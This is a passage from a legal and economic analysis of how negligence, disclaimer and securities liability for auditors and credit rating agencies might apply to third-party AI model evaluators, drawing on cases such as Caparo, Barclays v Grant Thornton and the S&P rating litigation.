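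The condition about independent inquiries could weaken an integrator's claim. If integrators normally run their own tests before launching a product, an evaluator can argue that it never expected anyone to act on its result alone.

The duty is also limited to the transaction the adviser had in mind. Lord Bridge adopted the reasoning of Lord Denning, who had dissented in *Candler v. Crane, Christmas & Co* (1951). In that case, an investor put £2,000 into a company after its accountants showed him its accounts, and a further £200 two months later. Denning would have held the accountants liable for the £2,000 but not the £200, because they knew he wanted the accounts to decide on the first investment.

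### Why an audit is for shareholders as a body

Touche Ross expected shareholders to read its report, and Caparo became a registered shareholder soon after Fidelity sent out the accounts. Caparo still lost because of the law's purpose in requiring an audit.

Shareholders own a company but leave the directors to run it. Parliament requires an independent auditor to report on the accounts so that the shareholders can judge the directors' performance and, acting together at a general meeting, correct or replace them. If a careless auditor fails to notice that a director is stealing, the company can sue the auditor for the lost money, and the shareholders benefit through the company. A shareholder who uses the report to decide whether to buy more shares is using it for another purpose, and Lord Bridge saw no difference between that shareholder and any other member of the public.

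Lord Bridge repeated Cardozo's warning about indeterminate liability. He also objected that a duty to everyone who found the accounts useful would entitle anyone to use the auditor's expertise for their own purposes. Caparo had paid Touche Ross nothing, and Touche Ross had not agreed to advise it on a takeover.

The buyer who lost money cannot sue, and the company that can sue may have lost little, which is the gap Justice Kennard complained of in *Bily*. Lord Bridge reached this result even though he was prepared to assume that a bid had been highly probable.

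*Caparo* is harder to apply to an AI evaluation, because an Act of Parliament sets the purpose of a company audit. Where no law requires the evaluation, a court would have to work out its purpose from the evaluator's contract with the developer, the report and what the two said to each other. If the evaluator agreed to test a model "to support customers' purchasing decisions", that purpose includes integrators. If the developer commissioned the test to decide whether the model was ready for release and later published the result, an integrator's position is much more like Caparo's.

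The UK Supreme Court applied the same limits strictly in *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018). A gambler named Hassan Barakat wanted to cash cheques at the Playboy Club's London casino. The club wanted a bank reference but also wanted to hide that it was for gambling, so an associated company, Burlington, asked for one without mentioning the club. The Italian bank replied that Barakat could be trusted for up to £1.6 million a week. It had no basis for saying so, since he had no account there at the time. His cheques bounced, and the club lost £802,940.

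The bank owed the club no duty because it had not known that the club existed. Lord Sumption said that the bank would have had to know both that the information was likely to reach another party and that part of the purpose of the reference was to inform that party. An integrator that obtains an evaluation through a reseller or a sister company could lose its claim in the same way, however bad the evaluation was.

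### Bannerman and the standard paragraph

*Caparo* protected auditors from claims by strangers, but not necessarily from claims by a bank they knew about. In the Scottish case *Royal Bank of Scotland plc v Bannerman Johnstone Maclay* (2002), the bank had lent money to a company that Bannerman audited and said it had relied on the audited accounts. Auditors have to consider whether a company can stay in business, which normally means looking at its borrowing. The bank argued that Bannerman therefore knew the bank would use the accounts when deciding whether to keep lending.

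Bannerman replied that this was not enough, because it had not prepared its report for the bank or intended the bank to rely on it. The judge, Lord Macfadyen, held that knowledge could create a duty without that intention. He also pointed out that Bannerman could have disclaimed responsibility once it knew about the bank. According to Asia Law Network's *Introduction to auditors’ liability in negligence*, he said he would not have found a duty if it had done so.

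The appeal judges agreed in May 2005 that the bank had a possible claim. They also treated the missing disclaimer as relevant, as Macdonald (2007) notes in *Alice in Wonderland (or how to extract millions from auditors)*. Both courts ruled before any trial of the facts, so neither decided whether Bannerman had been careless or had known what the bank alleged it knew.

In January 2003, before the appeal was decided, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), the main professional body for English accountants, recommended a paragraph for its members to add to audit reports. In it, the auditors state that their report is only for the company's members as a body and that, "to the fullest extent permitted by law", they "do not accept or assume responsibility to anyone other than the company" and those members. Lawyers call this a Bannerman clause, although the audit report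 in *Bannerman* did not contain one.

ICAEW argued that the disclaimer paragraph takes nothing away from the people an audit is meant to serve. In its view, the wording clarifies the *Caparo* position for readers and stops auditors from accidentally taking on a wider duty. That risk was real. CMS's *Audit opinion letters to include disclaimer of liability to third parties* quotes a 1994 ICAEW warning that accountants should assume they owe a duty to a known outsider whom they expect to rely on their work for a particular transaction.

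A rival body, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), opposed using the paragraph routinely because it was concerned that a standard disclaimer would make audit reports less valuable to readers. ACCA's *Technical Factsheet 84* advises members on when a disclaimer may be appropriate.

ICAEW was right that the law gave auditors a strong reason to disclaim, since a court had just counted the lack of a disclaimer against one of them. ACCA was concerned instead with how readers would view a report whose author refuses responsibility for it in the same document. A single firm could not easily act on ACCA's concern, however, because leaving out the disclaimer would expose it to a risk its competitors had avoided. Parliament could have settled the matter, but CMS's *Auditors and third party liability* reports that the government decided not to set out auditors' duties to outsiders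 in legislation.

### When a disclaimer has to be reasonable

After *Hedley Byrne*, a clearly worded disclaimer was almost always enough to avoid liability. Parliament changed that with the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which despite its name also covers notices to people who have no contract with the business. A business cannot use a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude liability for other losses its negligence causes, including financial ones, only if it is fair and reasonable to let it rely on the notice.

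The House of Lords applied the Act to house surveys in *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989). Mrs Smith was buying a modest house with a mortgage. Her lender hired a surveyor, charged her the fee and showed her the report, which disclaimed responsibility to her. The surveyor had not noticed that the support beneath the chimney had been removed, and the chimney later fell through the roof.

The surveyor was liable despite the disclaimer. In a second case that the Lords heard with hers, the Court of Appeal had reasoned that the disclaimer prevented any duty from arising, so the Act did not apply. Estates Gazette's *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)* explains that the Lords rejected that reasoning because it would have let any business escape the Act by careful drafting. A court should ask whether the defendant would have owed a duty without the disclaimer and, if so, whether the disclaimer is reasonable.

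Lord Griffiths considered whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could realistically have paid for separate advice, how difficult the surveyor's task was, and who could better bear the loss. All four factors supported Mrs Smith's case. She could not negotiate with the surveyor, a second survey would have strained her budget, checking the chimney was simple, and surveyors carry insurance.

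### Barclays and the hotel accounts

The wording of the Bannerman clause finally came before a court in *Barclays Bank v. Grant Thornton* (2015). Barclays had lent money to Von Essen Hotels on condition that it met certain financial targets. Grant Thornton produced two audit reports on Von Essen's accounts, separate from the audit that company law required. Barclays alleged that two hotel employees had falsified the figures and that Grant Thornton had carelessly failed to notice, so the company appeared to meet its targets when it did not. Von Essen collapsed in April 2011, and Barclays put its loss at about £45 million, according to Gowling WLG's *Court ruling is good news for auditors*.

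Grant Thornton denied that it had been careless, but it asked the court to dismiss the claim without a trial because of the disclaimer. The judge, Mr Justice Cooke, agreed. Grant Thornton had expected Barclays to see the reports, and the judge accepted that the firm could in principle have owed the bank a duty. But the firm had expressly refused responsibility to anyone except Von Essen and its director. CMS's *Effect of disclaimer clause in audit report* adds that Barclays had neither signed an engagement letter with the accountants nor paid them.

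Cooke also held that the disclaimer was reasonable, assuming the 1977 Act applied. Stephens Scown's *Effect of disclaimer of responsibility to third parties* notes that each report was only two pages long and that the disclaimer took up the first two paragraphs. Barclays complained that nobody had pointed the disclaimer out. Cooke answered that "sophisticated bankers can be expected to read documents put before them", in a passage DAC Beachcroft quotes. He thought Barclays must have expected such a clause, since auditors were well known for limiting their responsibility.

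That last reason is a little circular, because it makes the clause more reasonable the more auditors use it. But his main point is sound. A large bank that reads on the first page that the accountants accept no responsibility to it can ask them for a reliance letter or protect itself in the other ways that Lucas listed in *Bily*, whereas Mrs Smith could do none of these things.

An integrator could be on either side of that line. A multinational bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is much like Barclays. A start-up with six employees is closer to Mrs Smith, because it has little bargaining power and often cannot repeat the evaluator's tests. However, it helps the evaluator that AI testing is much harder than checking a chimney and that even a small business can usually read two pages. CMS thinks consumers and small businesses might get a different result from the one Barclays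 got.

A later case shows that auditors cannot count on a disclaimer to get a claim dismissed early. In *Amathus Drinks v. EAGK* (2023), the buyer of a company sued the accountants who had audited its completion accounts, which are used to settle the final price after a sale. The accountants had disclaimed responsibility to everyone but the company and its members. Mondaq's *How effective are Bannerman disclaimers* reports that the court refused to strike out the claim because the buyer had a realistic prospect of success. The decision only allowed the claim to go forward. Still, the accounts helped determine what the buyer would pay, which is hard to reconcile with a clause describing them as for the company alone.

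### Liability that auditors cannot exclude

An auditor has much less freedom to limit its liability to the company it audits. Section 532 of the Companies Act 2006 voids any term that excuses the auditor from liability to the company for negligence or breach of duty in the audit. For financial years starting before April 2008, the law also barred any cap on that liability.

The 2006 Act allows a liability limitation agreement, but the agreement can cover only one financial year, the shareholders must approve it, and it cannot reduce the auditor's liability below what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. If it sets a lower figure, the court substitutes a fair one. The Act also lets a company reimburse an auditor for the legal costs of successfully defending a claim.

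A British auditor can use a paragraph of the audit report to disclaim responsibility to a bank, but not to the client. The disclaimer damages the report's credibility less than it first appears to, because a reader who cannot sue still knows that the auditor could face professional discipline and a large claim from the company, or from its liquidator if the company fails.

No such rule protects a developer that hires an AI evaluator. The evaluator can cap its liability to the developer at its fee, subject to the general law on unfair terms, and disclaim responsibility to everyone else. Even if an AI evaluation carries the same kind of disclaimer as a company audit, an integrator may have much less reason to trust the evaluation.

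### What a partner's signature adds

British audit reports once carried only the name of the accounting firm. For financial years starting on or after 6 April 2008, the 2006 Act requires the partner in charge of the audit to sign in their own name on the firm's behalf. Supporters of such rules hope that partners will take more care when everyone can connect them with a failed audit. Under section 504, being named does not add to the partner's civil liability.

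Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the accounts of British companies before and after the signature rule, and used companies in other countries to allow for changes that would have happened anyway. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they relied on signs of it in the published accounts.

One sign of improvement was a fall in abnormal accruals after the rule took effect. These are the part of reported profit that comes from accounting estimates and is unusually large for a company of that kind. Companies also became less likely to report profits that just reached a target, which can be evidence of manipulation. Auditors qualified their opinions more often, and share prices responded more strongly to reported profits, which suggests investors trusted the figures more. Audit fees rose too, so companies seem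 to have paid for at least some of the improvement.

These results are hard to interpret because the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious and companies had less profit to overstate. Comparing British companies with foreign ones helps only to the extent that the crisis affected both in the same way.

In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, however, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) found no evidence that a similar Dutch rule had improved audits. In the United States, partners are named but do not have to sign personally. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) used several comparison groups and found little evidence that this had changed audit quality or fees. A personal signature may make some auditors more careful, but the evidence is too mixed to assume that it would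 do the same for AI evaluators.

The signature added no civil liability, so if the improvement in British audits was real, it probably came from reputation, fear of discipline or a stronger sense of personal responsibility. A signature could therefore have some value even in a report that carries a disclaimer. But British partners already worked under a regulator, and their firms were liable to their clients. The studies do not show how much a signature would help without those pressures.

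### Why American partners are named in a filing

In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, considered requiring partners to sign audit reports. Many accounting firms objected that a personal signature would increase partners' liability and make the audit look like one person's work instead of the firm's. In 2011 the board proposed printing the partner's name in the report without a signature, expecting this to bring most of the same benefits.

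Companies often include their audit reports in share-offering documents, so printing the audit partner's name raised a problem under section 11 of the US Securities Act. The named partner might have to give formal consent, and investors could then try to sue the partner personally as well as the firm. Firms also warned that collecting the consents could delay share offerings.

In December 2015 the board decided that firms should name the audit partner in a separate filing. For audit reports issued since 31 January 2017, the firm has had to do this on Form AP, normally within 35 days after the report first appears in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The audit report itself needs only the firm's signature. Investors can search a public database for the partner's other audits. The board accepted that investors would have to look in a second place for the name, in return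 for a lower risk of personal liability for the partner. Legislators who want a lead auditor to sign AI evaluations, as some American bills propose, also have to choose between putting the name in the report and putting it in a separate filing.

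## Credit rating agencies in the United States: opinions, disclaimers and issuer fees

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Like auditors, they usually take their fee from the company they assess, and strangers act on what they publish. A rating is largely a judgement about how a bond will perform, so it is closer than an audit of last year's accounts to an AI evaluator's conclusion that a system is "adequately safe". For decades the agencies avoided liability by arguing that their ratings were opinions, that the US Constitution protected them as speech, and that their disclaimers told investors not to rely on the ratings. Those arguments worked well for ratings published to everyone, but less well after the 2008 financial crisis for ratings aimed at a small group of buyers.

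### How agencies make and sell ratings

A company or bank that wants to sell bonds (the issuer) hires an agency and gives it information, some of it confidential. Analysts put the figures through a model, and a committee decides the grade. On S&P's scale, AAA is the highest grade, grades down to BBB are "investment grade", and anything lower is "junk". The issuer prints the grade in its sales documents. The agency publishes it with an explanation and may charge a further fee to keep it up to date.

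In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a special status for recognised rating agencies, and many regulated institutions may hold only bonds that those agencies have rated highly enough. Pension funds write similar rules for themselves. In *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc*, the California Court of Appeal (2014) described how an outside manager bought securities for CalPERS, the state's public pension fund, and how its compliance process blocked any trade if a required rating was missing or too low. A company that requires a signed result before it buys an AI model could end up with a similar check, in which staff confirm that the result exists without reading it.

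According to a New York federal court's 2009 ruling in *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co*, agencies once rated companies from public documents, without being asked, and charged investors to see the ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Under this issuer-pays arrangement, copying no longer reduces an agency's income, but an issuer that dislikes its rating can hire a different agency next time.

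### What happened when S&P changed who paid

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and the two agencies rated many of the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this difference to test whether the source of the fee affected the grade. It compared the S&P and Moody's grades of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's until S&P also began charging issuers, and then rose to match them. A general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain the rise, because it would have raised Moody's grades for the same bonds too.

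The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved it $51,000 a year, or about $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P raised its grades only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, as one would expect if the fees were influencing its grades.

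Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, offers a more favourable explanation. An issuer that hires an agency has more reason to share confidential information with it, so a higher grade may reflect good news the agency could not see before. He found that more optimistic grades from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. After the switch to issuer-pay, the accuracy and timeliness of these agencies' default predictions also improved relative to those of investor-paid agencies.

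Both accounts could be right, because an agency could learn more about all its clients and still be lenient with the most valuable ones. Better accuracy on average would then hide the leniency. Charging investors does not guarantee neutrality, since an investor that already owns a bond wants the bond's rating to stay high. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports a study in which the paying client's position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Legislators writing payment rules for AI verifiers face the same problem, because the developer is the obvious payer and also controls access to the model.

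### Enron and the free-speech defence

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, including some false statements. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official suing over a false statement about official conduct must prove "actual malice". This means the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Courts later applied the standard to some other speech on matters of public concern. The rating agencies argued that they were like financial newspapers and deserved the same protection. If they were right, an investor could not win a claim for negligent misrepresentation, because carelessness is not enough to prove actual malice.

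The argument succeeded in a lawsuit over the collapse of Enron, an American energy company. The three agencies had kept Enron's debt at investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. A Connecticut public waste authority that had lost about $220 million in a deal with Enron sued them. In 2005 Melinda Harmon, a federal judge in Texas, dismissed the claims. She applied the actual malice standard because the agencies had published the ratings nationally and the creditworthiness of such a large company was a matter of public concern.

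In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Compuware, a software company, that Moody's had defamed it in a credit rating. The court called the rating a "predictive opinion" that depended on a subjective weighing of complex factors, and said it contained nothing anyone could prove false.

### Ratings for a select group

Cheyne was a structured investment vehicle (SIV), a company that borrowed for short periods to buy longer-term assets that paid more interest. Many of its assets were bonds backed by American mortgages. When its notes fell due, it repaid them by selling new ones. Morgan Stanley arranged the deal and hired Moody's and S&P, which gave Cheyne's senior notes the same grades as US government debt. In August 2007 Cheyne's losses breached a limit in its rules, and a receiver had to take over and sell its assets. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, King County in Washington State and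 other institutions sued Morgan Stanley and both agencies.

In 2009 Judge Shira Scheindlin rejected the agencies' free-speech argument for dismissing the fraud claim against them. She accepted that the First Amendment usually protects ratings, but held that an agency does not get the same protection when it gives them to "a select group of investors rather than to the public at large" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings*, 2009). The Supreme Court had made a similar distinction in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), which concerned a credit report sent to five subscribers who were not allowed to pass it on.

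An AI evaluator that publishes its result to everyone may therefore have a stronger free-speech defence, and an integrator may find it harder to prove that it belonged to a limited group the evaluator meant to guide. The evaluator has neither advantage if it writes a confidential report that a developer shows to ten prospective customers, although those customers may rely on the report most.

### When an agency doubts its own rating

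Three years later the agencies asked Scheindlin to reject the fraud claim without a trial, arguing that ratings were only opinions. Scheindlin (2012), in *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated*, called them "fact-based opinions". By issuing a rating, an agency also tells readers that it has analysed data and drawn a conclusion from it. To prove fraud, the investors had to show that the ratings were misleading and that the agencies did not believe them.

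The investors had internal messages to support their case. Moody's lead analyst on Cheyne had written that there was "no actual data backing the current model assumptions". He also admitted not knowing the American mortgage-bond market in detail, although such bonds could make up half of Cheyne's assets. S&P's lead analyst had struggled to explain how the agency reached its figures "since there is no science behind it". Another S&P employee, discussing a deal that may or may not have been Cheyne, wrote that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Members of the rating committees testified that they had honestly believed the ratings. Scheindlin ruled that a jury should decide whom to believe.

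General disclaimers did not protect the agencies. The sales documents warned that investors could lose money, but Scheindlin pointed out that those warnings came from Morgan Stanley. The warnings also disclosed only that a loss was possible, while the investors complained that a top grade had misstated how likely a collapse was and had implied a detailed analysis that the agencies had not done. An evaluator would be open to the same complaint if its staff privately called a test meaningless and then signed a favourable result based on it.

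Scheindlin dismissed the fraud claim against Morgan Stanley because it had not written the ratings, but in October 2012 she let the investors sue it for negligent misrepresentation. She reasoned that a party with a duty to provide accurate information can breach that duty by passing on someone else's mistake, particularly if it withholds facts that would expose the mistake. A developer that shows an integrator a signed result while knowing the test was flawed could face a negligent misrepresentation claim even if the evaluator does not.

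The parties in *Abu Dhabi* settled on 26 April 2013, two weeks before the trial. Robbins Geller Rudman & Dowd, the investors' law firm, quotes a Reuters report that contrasts the case with more than three dozen others in which investors suing the agencies had failed to get past preliminary motions. The evidence in *Abu Dhabi* was unusually damaging, and most investors did not get far enough in their own cases to see any evidence.

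### The same investor in two states

The investors in *Abu Dhabi* had also claimed negligent misrepresentation, for which New York law requires a relationship close to a contract. In May 2012 Scheindlin allowed that claim to proceed, along with a similar one over another SIV, because the agencies had aimed the ratings at a select group of qualified investors. The agencies objected in their *Ratings Agencies Motion for Reconsideration* (2012) that this "select group" was fluid and contained thousands of institutions, but she refused to change her decision.

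That August a higher court took a stricter view of New York law. Anschutz, a Denver company, had bought auction-rate securities through Credit Suisse's San Francisco office. These are long-term investments whose interest rate is reset at regular auctions. When the auctions failed, Anschutz sued Moody's and the parent company of S&P. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided that New York law applied, mainly because the agencies were based in New York and had issued the ratings there. Anschutz lost because it had not alleged any direct contact with the agencies.

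Anschutz had brought a parallel case in a federal court in California, where in 2011 the judge refused to dismiss its negligent misrepresentation claim against the agencies. She accepted that qualified investors might number in the thousands, but thought they were still an identifiable group that the agencies knew would use the ratings. California follows *Bily*, which does not require contact between the parties. An evaluator that signs its results in San Francisco could therefore owe a duty that it would not owe in New York.

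### CalPERS and a warning not to rely

CalPERS held $1.3 billion in notes from Cheyne and two other SIVs, all with top ratings. It said it had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps more than $1 billion. It sued the agencies for negligent misrepresentation and did not allege fraud.

According to the complaint, an agency earned between $300,000 and $1 million for rating a typical SIV, compared with about $50,000 for a municipal bond of the same size. Part of the fee often depended on the SIV offering its notes to investors, which it could not do without a good rating. According to CalPERS's expert, a former Moody's employee, the agencies had foreseen that a market panic might stop SIVs from selling new notes, but assumed that the SIVs could then raise cash by selling their assets. She considered this the basic flaw in the ratings because she saw no basis for thinking that 28 SIVs could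 sell hundreds of billions of dollars in similar assets during the same panic.

The agencies asked the court to throw the case out under a California law against lawsuits meant to suppress public debate. At that stage, CalPERS only had to produce evidence that, if a jury believed it, would support its claim. The California Court of Appeal held in May 2014 that CalPERS had done so.

The court followed the approach Lucas had taken to audit reports in *Bily* when it considered whether a rating was merely an opinion. An expert's opinion can count as a statement of fact if the expert knows much more than the reader and the reader reasonably relies on that knowledge. The agencies had helped design the SIVs, and the contents of the SIVs' portfolios were so secret that Moody's restricted access to them even among its own staff. The ratings described the present as well as the future, because the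 agencies charged a "surveillance fee" to keep checking that each grade was still valid. An evaluator that sells continuous monitoring of a model may similarly find it hard to argue that its result described the model only on the day of the test.

On the evidence so far, the agencies also owed CalPERS a duty. By law, SIVs could sell their notes only to large qualified investors. The agencies had reviewed sales documents that said so and expected their ratings to appear in them. They therefore knew what kind of buyer would use the ratings and for what kind of purchase, as *Bily* requires.

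The agencies stated that ratings were not recommendations to "buy, sell or hold", and Moody's told users of its subscription website that they "should not rely on any credit rating or other opinion contained herein" when investing. Buyers also had to declare in the sales documents that they had investigated the notes themselves. The court held that these disclaimers and declarations did not defeat CalPERS's claim. The disclaimers did not disclose that the agencies might lack any reasonable basis for their ratings, and under California law a claimant's reliance is unjustified only if it was "preposterous or irrational". CalPERS was a sophisticated investor, but it could not check the portfolio because nobody would show it the contents. Moody's chief executive had told Congress that investors in this market lacked the data to do their own analysis.

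In *Barclays v. Grant Thornton*, an English judge enforced a disclaimer against an institution as sophisticated as CalPERS. Differences between the two cases partly explain the different results. Grant Thornton had refused responsibility to everyone but its client, and the judge treated that refusal as a reason the firm owed the bank no duty. The rating agencies had warned investors against relying on their ratings, even though that was the ratings' main use, and the California court asked only whether ignoring the warning was unreasonable. Barclays could also have demanded better protection before lending, while CalPERS had no practical way to verify the ratings. Integrators that cannot inspect a model or its test logs are closer to CalPERS in this respect.

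The court rejected two other defences at this stage. It left open whether free-speech protection applied, because the ratings had gone mainly to qualified investors but had also appeared on public websites. It also held that a 2006 federal law barring states from regulating how agencies produce ratings did not clearly block ordinary negligence claims. If Congress restricts state regulation of AI, developers and evaluators may similarly argue that the law blocks negligence claims, so its exact wording will matter.

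PLANSPONSOR's *CalPERS' Suit Against Ratings Agencies Survives* reports that California's Supreme Court declined to review the ruling. S&P paid CalPERS $125 million to settle in 2015, and Moody's paid $130 million in 2016. No American court appears to have held an agency liable for a careless rating after a full trial, although an Australian court did so in 2012.

### Independence as "puffery"

The US Justice Department took a different approach in February 2013, when it sued S&P under a 1989 statute that allows the government to seek penalties for frauds that affect banks. Its case concerned both the ratings and what S&P had said about itself. S&P had told investors that its ratings were objective and independent, and that conflicts of interest did not influence them. The government alleged that S&P had delayed or weakened changes to its rating models to avoid losing business.

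S&P replied that these assurances were "puffery", a legal term for vague self-praise that no reasonable person relies on. A federal appeals court had accepted this argument a few months earlier, when it rejected a lawsuit by shareholders of S&P's parent company over similar statements. But in July 2013 Judge David Carter refused to dismiss the government's case. He thought S&P's published policies were too definite to be puffery because they set out what its analysts must and must not do. He was also troubled that S&P's argument implied investors had no reason to believe the company was independent, even though its business depended on that independence.

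S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, with half going to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts acknowledging that business concerns had affected decisions about its models.

AI evaluators usually advertise their independence too. A statement such as "developers have no influence over our conclusions" is easier to test in court than a judgment that a system is "adequately safe", because e-mails and drafts can show whether developers had influence. If a developer persuaded the evaluator to drop an embarrassing test, the statement could be false even if every published score was accurate.

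### The 2010 refusal to be named as experts

Investors who sue a named expert under section 11 of the Securities Act avoid most of the obstacles in these cases. They do not have to prove negligence, and usually do not have to prove reliance. The expert has a defence if it shows that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. But the expert is liable only if it consented in writing to being named.

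For almost three decades, a recognised agency's rating did not count as an expert's certification under Rule 436(g), which the SEC adopted in the early 1980s. Issuers could therefore print ratings without asking for the agencies' consent. Investors in mortgage securities tried to sue the agencies as underwriters rather than as experts, because the agencies had helped to design the deals. As Scheindlin notes, the Second Circuit rejected this argument in 2011, holding that ratings belonged under section 11's provision on experts.

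After the financial crisis, Congress ended the exemption in Rule 436(g). The Dodd-Frank Act, signed on 21 July 2010, repealed the rule with immediate effect. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers name them in registered offering documents.

This was a minor problem for companies selling ordinary bonds, which could leave the rating out of the offering document. It was serious for companies selling asset-backed securities (bonds repaid from a pool of loans), because SEC rules required their offering documents to disclose the rating if the sale depended on getting one, as it usually did. These issuers could not comply without the rating agency's consent, and public sales of new asset-backed securities stalled. Private sales to large institutions could continue because section 11 applies only to registered offerings.

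Ford Credit, the car maker's lending arm, regularly sold bonds backed by car loans, and it asked the SEC for help. On 22 July, the day after the president signed the Act, SEC staff sent it a no-action letter, a written assurance that they would not recommend enforcement if it left the ratings out. Other issuers could rely on the letter too. It was due to expire in January 2011, but in November 2010 the staff extended it indefinitely. The SEC does not appear to have withdrawn it since.

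The agencies thus avoided the new liability by withholding their consent, and the SEC waived the disclosure rule so that the market could reopen. Investors still learned the ratings through other channels. If a legislature made AI evaluators liable only for results they agreed to have printed in a particular document, evaluators could avoid liability in the same way. If it also required developers to include a result in that document, evaluators could keep new models off the market by refusing consent, at least until the legislature or a regulator relaxed the rules.

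The agencies may also have overestimated their risk of liability, since Section 11 does not make an expert liable for every opinion that proves wrong. In 2011 the Second Circuit required proof that the speaker had not believed the opinion. *Omnicare* later allowed claims over misleading omissions as well, but a sincere and properly explained rating would still have been hard to challenge.

### Whether more liability made ratings better

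The Dodd-Frank Act also gave the SEC more power over the agencies and made it easier to begin a securities-fraud case against them. Langenbucher (2026) notes in *AI Gatekeepers* that the second change had limited practical effect. Still, the Act raised the agencies' legal and regulatory risk, so economists could check whether ratings improved.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared ratings of American corporate bonds before and after the Act and found no evidence that they became more accurate. After the Act, the agencies gave lower grades to similar companies and issued more false warnings, meaning junk grades for companies that did not default within a year. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them. These effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market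 share and so, on the study's reasoning, Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect.

Such caution makes sense for an agency that expects many lawsuits from investors over ratings that are too high and few from anyone over ratings that are too low. An AI evaluator in the same position could protect itself by failing more models, or by adding so many warnings to every result that integrators could no longer tell dangerous models from safe ones.

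The study has limits as evidence about liability. The agencies might have become more cautious even without the Act, because it came soon after a crisis that had badly embarrassed them. The economists tried to allow for the state of the economy, and found that the effects grew as the Act became more certain to pass. But the Act changed regulation and liability together, and the agencies never faced the section 11 claims that Congress had intended. The study was also of corporate bonds, not the mortgage securities where the worst failures had occurred.

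In *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (2017), deHaan found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis, even though debt investors relied on them less. He studied the effects of the crisis in general, so his results do not show that liability caused the improvement, but they make it harder to conclude that the reforms simply made ratings worse.

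## The Australian councils that sued Standard & Poor's

After a full trial, an Australian judge held S&P liable in November 2012 for a careless rating. Thirteen local councils in New South Wales had bought notes that S&P graded AAA and lost more than 90% of their money in less than two years. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* describes the judgment as probably the first against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct. Three appeal judges upheld nearly all of it in June 2014.

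### A bet on the price of credit insurance

ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, invented the product in about April 2006 and called it a constant proportion debt obligation. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, the trial judge agreed with evidence that it was "grotesquely complicated" (Jagot, 2012). The councils bought a version called the Rembrandt notes.

In effect, investors in the notes sold insurance against companies in two indices failing to pay their debts. They earned a yearly premium at the market price, known as the credit spread. If the spread later rose, they made a loss because they had sold the insurance for less than its current price. Every six months, the old contracts were replaced with new ones at the current price. A rise in spreads therefore caused an immediate loss and then a higher income. The notes did well if spreads later drifted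 back towards their long-run average.

The bet was 15 times the size of the investment, so $100 of notes insured $1,500 of debt. At that size, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the spread cost roughly $7 of every $100 invested, because the buyer of the insurance had locked in the lower price for about five years. After a loss, the design called for as much borrowing as the 15-times limit allowed. ABN Amro itself compared this to a gambler who doubles the bet after losing. If the notes' value fell below 10% of the original investment, they closed and investors lost more than 90% of their money.

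ABN Amro sold A$45 million of the notes to Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), which took deposits from councils. LGFS sold about A$16 million of them to the 13 councils. Associations of councils had owned LGFS until 2004, and the councils still trusted it to act in their interests. Spreads rose and stayed high during the financial crisis, and the councils' notes closed in October 2008.

### Where the AAA came from

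S&P rated the notes using a computer model that simulated about 100,000 possible ten-year futures. The notes qualified for AAA if they failed to pay in fewer than 0.728% of them, or 728 runs. Someone had to choose the model's main inputs beforehand, including the spread on the first day, the long-run average spread, how quickly spreads returned to that average, and how sharply they moved (their volatility).

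S&P had not finished its own model, so it was using one that ABN Amro had built for an earlier product. ABN Amro employed two former S&P staff and had a good idea of how the agency would test the notes. It worked out a set of inputs that would produce a AAA grade and pressed S&P to adopt them. At least one person at S&P thought the bank had effectively "gamed" the model.

The most damaging input was volatility. S&P had assumed 35% for another product based on the same indices, but with that figure ABN Amro's other inputs did not produce a AAA grade. The bank then told S&P in writing, five times, that the indices' actual average volatility was 15%. The true figure was 28% or 29%, and Jagot could not establish how the bank had arrived at 15%. S&P believed the bank and did not calculate the figure itself, although it could easily have done so. Jagot held that a reasonably competent agency had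 to check.

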